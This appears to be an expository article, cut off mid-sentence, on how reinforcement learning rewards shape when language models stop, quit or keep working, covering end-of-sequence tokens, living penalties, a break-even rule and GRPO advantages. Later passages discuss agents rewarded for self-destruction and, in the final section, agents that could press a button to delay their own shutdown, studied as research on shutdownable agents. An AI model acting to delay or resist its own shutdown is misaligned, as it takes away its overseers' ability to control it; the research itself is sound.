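# Stopping as a rewarded action in language-model reinforcement learning

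## How a language model ends an answer or a task

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a program or a second model scores the attempt, and an update makes the choices behind a high score more likely and those behind a low score less likely. The model can also choose to stop, so this training might teach it that giving up is worth more than trying. Something similar happens in older reinforcement learning, where designers often give an agent a small fixed penalty for every step (a living penalty). An agent with no quick way to its goal may then do best by ending the episode, even by crashing. Developers score language models in other ways, and whether any of these has the same effect depends on when the reward is given and how the training algorithm spreads it over the attempt.

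### Writing as a series of decisions

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To apply reinforcement learning, researchers treat the writing as a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that observes a state, takes an action and arrives in a new state. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, Han and Hu (2026) define the state at step t as the prompt x plus all the tokens so far, s_t = (x, y_<t), and the action as the next token, y_t. The next state is the old text with the new token added, so all the randomness comes from the policy, which is the model itself, treated as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability.

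One of those possible tokens is the end-of-sequence token, or EOS. It is an ordinary member of the vocabulary, which for Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026). The policy gives EOS some probability at every position, including the first. In Han and Hu's formulation, any other token lengthens the text and receives zero reward. Choosing EOS brings the entire reward for the answer and moves the process into an absorbing state, which it never leaves and which gives no further reward. In *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment, a meaningless padding token has probability one at every position after EOS.

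An update that slightly changes the probability of EOS can greatly change how long a model works. If a policy gave EOS the same probability q at every position, its answers would average 1/q tokens, so raising q from 0.001 to 0.002 would cut the average from 1,000 tokens to 500. In real models, the probability varies widely by position, and EOS is close to impossible in the middle of a word and close to certain after a finished answer.

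In games and robotics, as Yang and colleagues point out, the environment usually determines that an episode is over when the agent reaches the goal, fails, or uses up a fixed number of steps. A chess game ends at checkmate, and a walking robot's episode typically ends when it falls. The agent can steer towards such a state, but it usually has no action that serves only to end the episode. A language model has such an action available at every step. The length of the episode therefore results from the policy and also affects training, a complication that Yang and colleagues regard as absent from the classic setting.

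*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) studies training on human preferences, where a reward model (a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer) scores the complete answer. Only EOS carries that score. The other tokens carry at most a KL penalty, a deduction for moving away from the probabilities of a reference model. Since no partial answer earns a real reward, the paper proposes treating the whole answer as a single action instead of treating each token as one. A method built on that view outperformed the standard token-level method in the paper's experiments. The single action still includes the decision to stop, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, ending with EOS.

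### The ways an episode ends

A plain answer to a question ends when the model emits EOS. A reasoning model first writes out its reasoning at length, closes it with a special token, and then writes the answer. The closing token does not end the episode, but after it the model can no longer change the result by thinking more. *ESTAR* (2026) makes closing the reasoning a separate decision. Its model learns to propose stopping points within its own reasoning, and a classifier checks each proposal. If the classifier's score reaches 0.9, the system adds the closing token and prompts the model for the answer.

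Agents that use tools work in a loop. The model writes a message containing a tool call, such as a shell command, a program runs the call and returns the output, and the model writes again. EOS ends only a turn, and what ends the task depends on the loop. The coding agent in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ends the episode with a submit command, and a test suite then checks the code. The command takes no arguments, so it is the same whether the work is good or hopeless. *SWE-Master* (2026) likewise runs its agent until it submits or reaches a maximum number of steps.

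Other loops have no submit command. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) runs robots with the kind of loop used for coding agents, and a response without a tool call ends the task. An agent in such a loop can end the task by accident if it describes its next step but doesn't call the tool.

A model can also abstain, ending the attempt with a refusal or an "I don't know". Usually this is ordinary text followed by EOS, which the grader has to recognise as an abstention. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) makes abstention a distinct action by adding a token for it to the vocabulary. The token halts generation immediately and gives a fixed reward, above 0 and at most 1. An answer that ends in EOS receives 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

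Finally there is truncation, where the attempt hits a limit on tokens or turns. Han and Hu need every answer to end eventually for their mathematics to work, and they note that in practice a maximum length guarantees it. Training software can spot these cases easily. Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py*, part of the company's open-source training library TRL, counts an answer as truncated if its last token is neither EOS nor padding. (Some recipes go further and penalise the missing EOS.)

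The training system can also end an attempt well before it reaches any limit. *ESPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) monitors each attempt during training and cuts it off when the model's token choices and the attempt's estimated prospects suggest that it cannot recover. The attempt receives a failure reward at that point. The update treats the cutoff as a final failure, although the policy did not choose to stop there.

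### Stopping, quitting and truncation

Stopping means any ending that the policy chooses, whether or not the task is done. A model that answers 17 × 6 with 102 and then emits EOS has stopped correctly. Quitting means stopping while the task is unfinished and further work still has some chance of success, as when a coding agent with forty turns left submits code with two test failures it might have fixed. Truncation is an ending forced by a limit rather than chosen by the policy, as when a model halfway through a proof reaches its limit of 8,000 tokens and the text breaks off mid-sentence.

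Quitting is harder to recognise than these examples suggest, because it depends on the chance of success from that point onwards, which the text does not show. A model can write "I could not find a solution" without quitting, if the problem has none, and it can quit by writing a confident guess instead of doing the remaining work. Researchers can estimate the chance of success. Davidov and colleagues show that with a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty, the expected future reward at any point equals the probability that the attempt will succeed from there, and they train a small network on the model's internal activations to predict it. Such an estimate can miss quitting, however, because it gives the chance of success for the model as it now behaves. If a model nearly always gives up at a certain point, its estimated chance there is close to zero even where more effort would have been worthwhile,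 so quitting appears to sacrifice almost no expected reward.

Truncation also differs from a chosen ending in how the algorithm should value what comes next. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a standard software library for reinforcement learning, calls an ending a termination when it depends on the state reached, and a truncation when time ran out. No reward can follow a termination, so the value of what comes next is zero. After a truncation, the algorithm should add an estimate of the reward the agent would have received if it had continued. The paper's example is a car race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is treated as a termination, a car that would crash just past the line loses no reward. If it is treated as a truncation, training favours driving as though the race continued, which is safer and slower.

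*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues for distinguishing episodes that end naturally from those cut off by a time limit. It adds that when the time limit is part of the task itself, the agent needs to know how much time is left. Formulations for language models often don't make this distinction. Li and colleagues, for instance, define the ordinary episode as ending at EOS or at the maximum length, and reward whatever text exists by then.

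### Reward, return and advantage

A reward is the number that an agent receives at one step. The return from a step is the sum of all later rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1. If the only reward comes at the end, every token then has the same return. For example, in a successful answer of 900 tokens, the first and last tokens both have a return of 1.

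Algorithms use the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), to measure how much an action helped, since returns alone don't show this. V(s) is the expected return from state s if the policy continues as usual, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a. Suppose a model is halfway through a problem and has a 40% chance of solving it, so V = 0.40. If it emits EOS now, before giving an answer, its return is 0, so the advantage of EOS is −0.40. A token that raises its chance to 45% has an advantage of +0.05. Training raises the probability of actions with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative ones.

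The difficulty is that nobody knows V and Q exactly. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, usually trains a second network, the critic, to estimate V. At each token it computes how far events departed from the critic's estimate,

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

and the advantage of a token is a sum of these departures from that token to the end, with later ones often counting for less. PPO also clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability, which removes the incentive to move far from the old policy in one update. At EOS the sum has only one term and no next state, so the advantage is simply R − V(s). If the critic put the chance of success at 0.3 just before EOS, a correct answer gives EOS an advantage of +0.7 and a wrong one −0.3.

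Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, does without the critic. Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model makes several attempts at the same prompt (64 in their experiments), and the advantage of attempt i is its reward compared with those of the group:

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token in the attempt receives this same advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping. The original version also has a KL penalty, but TRL leaves it out by default, according to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation. Without the penalty, only the advantages push token probabilities up or down.

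### One group of four attempts

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a maths problem and only the first succeeds, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. TRL's code uses the sample standard deviation, here 0.5, so the successful attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.5 = +1.5 and each of the others has (0 − 0.25)/0.5 = −0.5. Using the population standard deviation would change these to about +1.73 and −0.58, but only the signs matter here, and they stay the same. The endings below are invented to show the range.

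| Attempt | How it ends | Reward | Advantage of each token | Advantage of EOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct answer after 400 tokens, then EOS | 1 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| B | Wrong answer after 600 tokens, then EOS | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| C | "I can't solve this" after 50 tokens, then EOS | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| D | Cut off at 1,000 tokens | 0 | −0.5 | No EOS |

The last column follows from which tokens the loss covers. In Hugging Face's code, the loss covers every token the model wrote, including EOS, and skips only text from other sources, such as tool output. The update therefore makes EOS more likely after the text of attempt A and less likely after the texts of B and C. Attempt D contains no EOS, so the update affects EOS only indirectly there. It lowers the probability of D's tokens, and because probabilities must sum to one, every alternative at those positions, including EOS, becomes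 slightly more likely.

A good critic would have assigned credit differently. In attempt A, the correct answer was already written before EOS, so V was perhaps 0.98 and stopping there deserved an advantage of about +0.02. GRPO gives it +1.5, as much as the step that solved the problem. In attempt C, the estimated chance of success would have dropped when the model began to write "I can't", so it had little further to fall by the time EOS came. GRPO gives −0.5 to every token in C, including any sensible work at the start. *SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this uniform credit as a bottleneck in current training, since the outcome separates good attempts from bad ones but not good tokens from bad ones within an attempt.

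Every token in attempts B and C also receives the same advantage, −0.5, although one attempt worked through 600 tokens and got the answer wrong while the other gave up after 50. If attempt A had failed too, all four rewards would equal the mean and every advantage would be zero, so the update would neither encourage nor discourage quitting.

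## When ending an episode pays: the living penalty and the break-even rule

In the group of four attempts, a wrong answer of 600 tokens and a surrender after 50 both scored 0 because the extra 550 tokens carried no penalty. With a living penalty of 0.001 per token, the wrong answer would score −0.6 and the surrender −0.05, so giving up would score higher than answering wrongly. Whether giving up would also beat a serious attempt depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed and how many tokens it would take.

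A living penalty can make ending an episode worthwhile because the value after termination is zero, which is better than a negative return from continuing. If every way of continuing gives a total reward of −2, the agent does better by ending the episode at once.

### Russell and Norvig's grid world

The standard textbook example comes from the chapter *Making Complex Decisions* in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. An agent moves around a grid four squares wide and three high, with a wall in one square. It starts in the bottom left corner. The top right corner is an exit worth +1, and the square just below it is an exit worth −1. Each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and to each side 10% of the time. An agent that hits a wall stays where it is.

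Every square except the exits gives the same reward, which is therefore the reward per step. There is no discounting. At −0.04 per step, an agent that reaches the good exit after ten steps has a return of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Changing only this number changes the best policy:

| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Go to the nearest exit, even if it is the one worth −1 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to +1 and risk slipping into −1 |
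| −0.04 | Take the longer, safer route to +1 |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk at all, even if this means walking into a wall many times |
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits forever |

Other policies are best in the gaps between these ranges. In *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, lecture notes on the same grid, Gao (2021) observes that the best policy becomes more cautious as conditions improve.

The first row is the classical case of an agent that does best by giving up. The bad exit is four moves from the start and the good exit is five, so if the penalty per step is high enough, the agent gets a higher return by taking the bad exit.

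The first threshold can be calculated from the square to the left of the bad exit. An agent there that heads for the good exit needs 2.33 steps on average, allowing for slips, and its average exit reward is 0.75 because it sometimes slips into the bad exit. An agent that heads for the bad exit needs 1.38 steps on average, and its average exit reward is −0.82. Heading for the good exit therefore raises the average exit reward by 1.57 but takes 0.95 more steps, so it stops being worthwhile once the penalty per step exceeds 1.57/0.95, or about 1.65.

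The book's value of 1.6284 is slightly off. For the corner square directly below the bad exit, the same method gives a switch at about 0.453, while the book gives 0.4278. The other two thresholds match the book's.

A reward scheme can make giving up worthwhile in some states and not in others. With a penalty of 0.5 per step, an agent in that corner should walk into the bad exit, while an agent at the start should still go for the good one. The penalty is the same in both places, but the agent in the corner can expect less reward from continuing.

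### Adding a constant and multiplying by one

For any fixed policy in the grid, the expected return is

V = X + rN,

where X is the average exit reward, r the reward per step and N the average number of steps. Adding a constant k to every step's reward raises this by kN. Policies with long episodes gain more from a positive k than policies with short ones, and lose more from a negative k, so their order can change. Multiplying every reward by a positive number m turns V into mV for every policy, and the order stays the same.

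Suppose an agent can finish a task in 10 steps for a total reward of 1, or crash in 2 steps for a total reward of 0. Finishing is better, but subtracting 0.2 from the reward at every step changes the return to 1 − 2 = −1 for finishing and −0.4 for crashing, so crashing becomes better. Multiplying the original rewards by 5 instead gives 5 for finishing and 0 for crashing, so finishing is still better.

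If every episode had the same length, the subtraction would lower every policy's return by the same amount and leave their ranking unchanged. Discounting doesn't remove the effect of episode length. With γ below 1, the return of an N-step episode changes in magnitude by k(1 − γ^N)/(1 − γ), which still grows with N.

The order of the policies changes because, in practice, k is added only until the episode ends, and the value after that stays at zero. If the absorbing state after the end also gave a reward of k at every step, each policy's value would shift by exactly k/(1 − γ) and the order would stay the same.

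Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove a version of this in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They study AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that can learn any computable environment, and a simpler agent that knows its environment from the outset. The probabilities in these models can add up to less than 1. They interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, after which it receives no observations and takes no actions. Death has no assigned reward, but they show that this is equivalent to adding a death state with a reward of 0.

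Their main results on behaviour apply to an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, and at least one available action has some value, the agent avoids any action that brings certain death. If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. Shifting rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 turns death from the worst outcome into the best. A designer could prevent this reversal by adding an explicit death state and shifting its reward along with the others.

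Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the effect as a safety device, since an agent with negative rewards would have reason to destroy itself once it could. They concede that such an agent would itself be dangerous. Their agents also cannot be computed, so the theorems establish what is optimal, not what any trained system does.

### When nobody chose the sign

Designers can create a living penalty without meaning to, for example through their choice of reward formula in adversarial imitation learning. In this method, an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of a hand-written reward. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert, and the agent receives more reward for steps that look like the expert's. Researchers have used several formulas to turn D into a reward.

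*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the choice of reward formula can bias an agent toward longer or shorter episodes. With D as the discriminator's output, −log(1 − D) is always positive, so every extra step adds to the return, while log D is always negative, so every extra step subtracts from it. At D = 0.5, where the discriminator can't tell the agent from the expert, the two rewards are about +0.69 and −0.69. Because the usual algorithms also assign zero value to the state after the episode ends, the first formula rewards an agent for staying alive and the second rewards it for finishing, whatever the expert did.

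Their worked example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another agent goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again and then to the goal. With a fully trained discriminator and the positive reward, the move from 1 to 2 earns about 0.3, the move to the goal 0.477, and the move backwards close to nothing. With γ = 0.99, the expert's path has a return of about 0.77 and the detour about 1.06. The detour earns more, even though the expert never moves backwards, because the agent collects the reward for moving from 1 to 2 twice.

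The paper's experiments support this. One used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls into a bad pose. With the discriminator's output fixed at 0.5, the agent received the same positive reward at every step, whatever it did. It had no information from the expert, yet it still reached about a third of the expert's score. On simulated robot-arm tasks that call for speed, the positive reward failed completely even with 600 human demonstrations.

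A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative, and it creates the opposite bias. Early in training the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy steps, so most rewards are negative, and Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents commonly learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert. To correct this, they also learn a reward for the state after the episode ends, which would otherwise default to zero.

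*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tests, includes one called EarlyTerm that reduces the problem to three states. The agent can move back and forth between the first two until a limit of 10 steps, or move from the second to the third, which ends the episode. The best policy is to keep going in the version where every reward is +1, and to end the episode as soon as possible in the version where every reward is −1. A correct learning algorithm should pass both versions.

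Three public implementations of the same imitation algorithm were each run with 15 random seeds. Two matched the expert when rewards were positive and did worse than random choice when rewards were negative. The third showed the opposite pattern. A benchmark score on a task with variable episode length can therefore depend more on a coding decision about the sign of the reward than on what the agent learned.

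The same test exposed a different fault in an algorithm that learns its reward from comparisons between pieces of behaviour. The implementation compared only pieces of equal length, which all had the same total reward in EarlyTerm, so the comparisons could not show whether a step was worth +1 or −1. The agent kept its random initial reward, and its results ranged from expert to no better than chance.

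Ending early does no harm if the only way to end is to succeed. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) tested a constant negative reward in three rooms. In a simple room where only the goal ends the episode, this reward alone taught the agent the task every time. In a second room, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success. The agent went to the nearest door. The paper reports its success rate as 25% in one place and 38% in another, while picking a door at random would give 25%. In a third room, the agent must open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode either way, and the agent never succeeded.

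Learning a single reward for the state after the end did not solve this. Jena and colleagues' version of Kostrikov's method succeeded only 26% of the time in the room with four doors, which they attribute to its treating all endings alike. The two-signed formula reached 97% and the always-negative formula with a trained discriminator reached 93%, but with 20 episodes for each of three random seeds, that difference is too small to show which is better. A living penalty favours the quickest exit, so a separate reward has to make the right exit worth the extra steps. A language model can similarly end an attempt with a correct answer, a guess or a refusal.

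### The break-even rule

All these cases come down to comparing the value of going on with the value of ending now. Suppose an agent can quit immediately or commit to finishing its attempt. Let

- R be the reward for success,
- w the cost of failure, so that failing gives −w,
- e the reward for quitting,
- c the cost of each step,
- L the number of steps that remain, or its average if the number varies,
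- p the chance that the attempt will succeed.

Going on is worth pR − (1 − p)w − cL, and quitting is worth e. Quitting is better when

e > pR − (1 − p)w − cL.

Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives p(R + w) < e + w + cL, so quitting pays when

p < (e + w + cL) / (R + w).

The right-hand side is the break-even success rate, p*. Suppose R = 1, c = 0.01 and L = 30, with no penalty for failure and no reward for quitting. Then p* = 0.3/1 = 30%. If an agent has a 20% chance of success, its expected return from continuing is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so it should quit and take 0. If it has a 40% chance, the expected return is +0.1 and it should continue. A fixed deduction per token is a living penalty of this kind, though length penalties in practice also take other forms.

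By this rule, the reward pays an agent to quit when p is below p*. Quitting is neutral when p equals p*, and costly when p is above it. The gain from quitting is (R + w)(p* − p), which is negative when quitting is costly. The following cases all have R = 1 and an agent with a 20% chance of success:

| Scheme | Break-even success rate | Quitting at p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Each step costs 0.01, 30 steps remain | 30% | Paid: gains 0.10 |
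| Each step costs 0.01, 20 steps remain | 20% | Neutral |
| Each step costs 0.01, 5 steps remain | 5% | Costly: loses 0.15 |
| Steps are free, failing costs 0.5, quitting gives 0 | 33% | Paid: gains 0.20 |
| Steps are free, failing and quitting both cost 0.5 | 0% | Costly: loses 0.30 |

The last two rows show that a penalty for failure gives an agent a reason to quit only if quitting avoids the penalty. More generally, as long as success is worth more than failure, p* is above zero only when e + w + cL is above zero. An agent can therefore gain by quitting while success is still possible only if quitting scores better than failing or the remaining steps carry a penalty.

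Multiplying R, w, e and c by the same positive number leaves p* unchanged, and so does adding the same constant to the reward for every kind of ending. For example, scoring success, failure and quitting as 1, −1 and −1 is equivalent to scoring them as 2, 0 and 0. Adding a constant to the reward for every step does change p*, because the constant is counted once for each of the L remaining steps. In the first row of the table, subtracting an extra 0.01 per step would double p* to 60%.

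Since p is the agent's own chance of success, the same scheme can reward a weak agent for quitting and penalize a stronger one for it. This fits what Kostrikov and colleagues saw at the start of training, when agents ended episodes early. Whether a scheme rewards quitting can therefore change as the agent improves during training, or differ between an easy problem and a hard one.

### An agent that can quit later

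The rule assumes that once an agent continues, it must incur the living penalty for all L steps. Most agents can stop at any point, which gives them more reason to continue now, because they can try for a while and give up only if the attempt is going badly.

Suppose the attempt takes 30 steps, with a penalty of 0.01 each, and has a 25% chance of success, with the other rewards as before. Under the rule, the break-even rate is 30%, so the agent should quit. But suppose the first 10 steps reveal whether the approach will work. Those steps incur a total penalty of 0.10. In a quarter of cases the approach works, and the agent incurs another 0.20 in penalties and receives the reward of 1, for a net gain of 0.80. In the other cases it quits and gets nothing more. The expected return is −0.10 + 0.25 × 0.80 = +0.10, so starting is worthwhile, and the true break-even rate is 12.5%, not 30%.

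The exact condition compares quitting with one more step followed by the best choice afterwards:

V(s) = max{ e, −c + average of V(next state) }.

Here V(s) is the best expected return from state s, and an agent that reaches the end of its attempt receives R or −w as before. The option to quit later can't lower the value of continuing, provided that quitting later earns as much reward as quitting now. The simple rule can therefore be wrong only when it favors quitting. If p is above p*, quitting now always has a lower expected return than continuing. If p is below p*, quitting now has a higher expected return than committing to finish the attempt, but working a little longer before deciding whether to quit may be better still.

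The two conditions diverge more when an agent can learn early that it is failing, for example from tests that run after each edit. If the agent learns nothing about its progress until the final grade, the option to quit later is worth little and the simple rule is nearly exact.

### The policy has to try the exit

Quitting is optimal when it earns more reward than continuing, but training reinforces only what the policy actually does. If no attempt ends in a refusal, training cannot reinforce refusing, even where refusing would have scored better. To learn to quit, the policy must also quit often enough during training in the states where quitting earns more reward.

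Freire and colleagues tested the equivalent problem with a rewarded goal instead of a rewarded exit. In their Branching task, an agent chooses between two actions 10 times in a row. Any wrong choice leads to a dead end and only the complete correct path earns a reward, so a random policy finds it once in 1,024 attempts on average. The algorithm that learned from comparisons scored lower on this task than algorithms that had an expert's demonstrations to copy, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of finding the path. The same difficulty applies to any rewarded behaviour that the policy rarely produces.

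In classical tasks, the exit is usually easy to find. An untrained walking robot falls over within moments, and an agent in the grid world enters the bad exit by accident. A language model can also emit EOS early by accident. It is less likely to produce an explicit refusal by chance, because that takes a whole sequence of words that the grader recognises. Experiments with rewards for abstaining suggest that models rarely try it unprompted.

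The effect of rarity is large. In basic policy-gradient training, the average push on an action's score (the number the model converts into a probability) is the action's probability times its advantage. With equal advantages, an exit the policy takes once in 10,000 opportunities therefore gets a thousandth of the push of one it takes once in 10. With 64 attempts per prompt, as in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, a model that refuses in 1% of attempts would produce at least one refusal in about 47% of groups. At a refusal rate of 0.01%, fewer than 1 group in 150 would contain a refusal for the algorithm to compare with the other attempts.

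## Rewards for the final outcome only

When developers train a model on maths or coding problems, they often use the simplest reward available: 1 for a correct final result and 0 for anything else, with no penalty per token and γ = 1. In the break-even rule this means R = 1 and w = e = c = 0, so

p* = (0 + 0 + 0) / (1 + 0) = 0.

Quitting has a higher expected reward than trying only when the chance of success is below p*. Under this reward p* is 0, so quitting is never better. A model that quits when its chance of success is p loses p in expected reward, which is 0.40 at a 40% chance and 0.01 at a 1% chance. When success is impossible, quitting and trying both earn 0. The option to quit later doesn't change this, because continuing never has a negative value.

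Since the reward doesn't penalise tokens, it also favours any further work that raises the chance of success, however small the gain or long the work. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, trained a trillion-parameter model to reason at three levels of effort. At medium effort, the model averaged 8,085 tokens per answer and solved 90.8% of the problems in AIME 2026, an American school mathematics competition. At high effort, it averaged 20,817 tokens and solved 91.4%. If that small difference is real, an outcome-only reward favours high effort, even though it uses about 12,700 more tokens per answer.

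When only the final outcome is rewarded, a guess is never worse than a refusal, because it may be right. Refusal rates tend to fall under such rewards. In one reasoning trace from *Ring-Zero*, the model is unsure how to read a problem, writes that it will "wing it" and answers 2. Tang and colleagues suspect that such phrases come from internet forums in the pretraining data, so the trace is weak evidence that the reward taught the model to guess.

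Setting the discount factor γ below 1 can give a model a reason to finish sooner, but it doesn't give it a reason to quit. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves that discounting a final reward leaves the best policy unchanged if all episodes have the same length. If episodes can end early, success at step T is worth γ^T, so earlier success is worth more. *ProCredit* (2026), which adds rewards for progress, calls this effect a length tax. Even a late success is worth more than quitting, which earns 0.

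### Scoring failure as −1

If failure scores −1 instead of 0, p* stays at zero as long as quitting also scores −1, because a penalty for failure favours quitting only if quitting avoids it. If quitting still scored 0, p* would rise to 50%.

In GRPO, even the advantages stay the same. With one success in a group of four, the rewards 1, −1, −1 and −1 have a mean of −0.5 and a sample standard deviation of 1, so the advantages are +1.5 for the success and −0.5 for each failure, as before.

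Discounting is the exception, because a failure at step T then scores −γ^T. At γ = 0.9, failing after one step scores −0.9 and failing after ten steps scores about −0.35, so a model with no chance of success would do best by stalling.

### When every attempt fails

If every attempt at a prompt fails, every advantage is zero and GRPO learns nothing from the group.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) deliberately use this property in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*. Their method scores reasoning about sound clips against a list of yes-or-no criteria. It discards any criterion that all the attempts pass or all fail, because it can't affect the advantages. If no criteria are left, every attempt receives a reward of 0.5, which also leaves the advantages unaffected.

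Every attempt in a group can fail even when the problem is solvable. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts contains no success with probability (1 − p)^G. At a success rate of 1%, this happens in 85% of groups of 16 and 53% of groups of 64. Quitting such a problem lowers the expected reward by 0.01, but most groups contain no evidence of that loss.

Suppose instead that one of 16 attempts succeeds, 14 fail after serious work and one gives up at once. The success has an advantage of +3.75, and each of the others has −0.25, including the one that gave up. Serious work is better than giving up only on average: the 15 serious attempts have a mean advantage of about +0.02, compared with −0.25 for giving up.

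PPO's critic produces the same tie between quitting and failing. Once the critic has learned that the model can't solve a problem, V is 0 at every token, so a final reward of 0 gives an advantage of 0 in both cases. While the critic still overestimates the model's chances, both quitting and continuing until the model fails tend to have negative advantages.

When the outcome reward provides no gradient on a prompt, the other terms in the objective determine what the model learns from it. A KL penalty, for example, pulls the model back towards the reference model's behavior on unsolvable problems. In GRPO, even a small extra reward can have a large effect, because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four attempts are all wrong and three of them earn 0.1 for correct formatting, the advantages are +0.5 for those three and −1.5 for the fourth, the same as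 if correct formatting had earned a full point.

Updates from one prompt also change the model's behavior on others, since it uses the same weights for all of them. A model that learns to work longer on solvable problems may also work longer on hopeless ones. As the model improves, fewer groups fail completely. Tang and colleagues compared four algorithms with the same model and data, and found that two that strengthen the updates on unlikely tokens reduced the share of all-fail groups much faster than plain GRPO.

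### Rewards that also check the format

Tang et al. and Yu et al. both report how answer length changed during training, but both also rewarded the model for placing its reasoning and answer inside the required tags, so neither used a pure outcome reward.

| Ending | Pure outcome reward | Tang and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, correct format | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong answer, correct format | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
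| Cut off before an answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under either of the last two rewards, a quick "I don't know" inside the answer tags would earn the format reward, while an attempt that was cut off at the length limit would earn nothing. Let t be the chance that continuing ends in truncation. With the *Ring-Zero* reward, continuing has an expected reward of 2p + (1 − p − t) = 1 + p − t and quitting in the correct format earns 1, so quitting earns more on average whenever t is greater than p. With the audio reward, quitting earns more on average only when t is greater than 9p.

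Quitting a problem with a 5% chance of success and a 30% chance of truncation would therefore gain 0.25 under the first reward and lose 0.015 under the second. If the model is certain to finish in time and in the correct format, t is 0 and both rewards have a break-even rate of zero, like the pure outcome reward.

### Answers that keep growing

Tang and colleagues started from a model with no training in step-by-step reasoning and gave it maths problems, with 16 attempts at each. They raised the limit on answer length in stages from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. Answers grew longer and rewards rose as training went on, so the answers may have grown partly because longer reasoning was useful.

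But answers also grew on easy questions that the model already got right on the first attempt. The researchers call this "length inertia". In a test on a smaller model, answers were nearly twice as long with a limit of 32,000 tokens as with a limit of 16,000, but the reward was only marginally higher.

The researchers explain that longer answers are a safer way for the model to secure high cumulative rewards. This can't be literally true, because the reward comes once per attempt and doesn't accumulate with length. Longer attempts do get more weight in the update, because the first stage of training summed the loss over all tokens without dividing by their number. When the researchers divided by the number of tokens instead, answer length stayed flat. Both runs used the same reward, so the difference came from the update rule.

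Answers to easy questions probably grew longer because of training on harder ones. If all 16 attempts at an easy question are correct and well formatted, every advantage is zero, as it is when all 16 fail. The main loss then doesn't favor longer answers to that question, however it weights each token.

The format rule had a separate effect on length. An early version didn't require the model to emit EOS after its answer, so once the answer was complete, stopping and continuing earned the same reward here too. The model kept producing garbled text after its answer, and outputs quickly became longer while the reward stayed flat. A stricter rule prevented this by giving credit only to answers that ended properly.

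### Answers that shrink to almost nothing

Yu and colleagues saw the opposite when they trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that accepts audio, on multiple-choice questions about sound clips, with eight attempts per question and a limit of 1,024 tokens. Under plain GRPO, the average answer length held steady briefly, then fell to almost nothing by the end of the 400 training steps.

Accuracy still rose on all three test sets, from 65.2% to 75.2%, from 56.7% to 62.2% and from 60.6% to 63.1%. The model had largely stopped writing out its reasoning, but it continued to choose an answer. Skipping the reasoning loses little reward on multiple-choice questions, since a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

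The researchers say the terse answers maximise the outcome reward, but their other results suggest that the model could have scored higher. A version trained with a length penalty and extra rewards for good reasoning kept its answers at a stable length and reached 78.0%, 65.8% and 65.9%. If fuller reasoning accounts for that improvement, the plain GRPO model lost about three percentage points of accuracy by stopping too soon, and training shortened its answers even though longer ones would have earned more reward.

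Answers grew longer in one study and shorter in the other, so a reward for correctness and format does not by itself determine which way length changes. The studies differ in model, task, token limit and loss function, and comparing them can't identify which of these caused the opposite results.

### Training an agent not to prefer longer episodes

An outcome-only reward is neutral about episode length only when length doesn't affect the chance of success. If more time improves that chance, the reward favours longer episodes, and an agent that could delay its own shutdown would have a reason to do so. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested a reward intended to remove this preference, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), where a trajectory is one complete episode.

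The agent moves around a small grid and collects coins until a set number of steps has passed. It can press a button that delays the end. It plays a series of episodes in the same grid, and in episode i the reward for a coin of value c is

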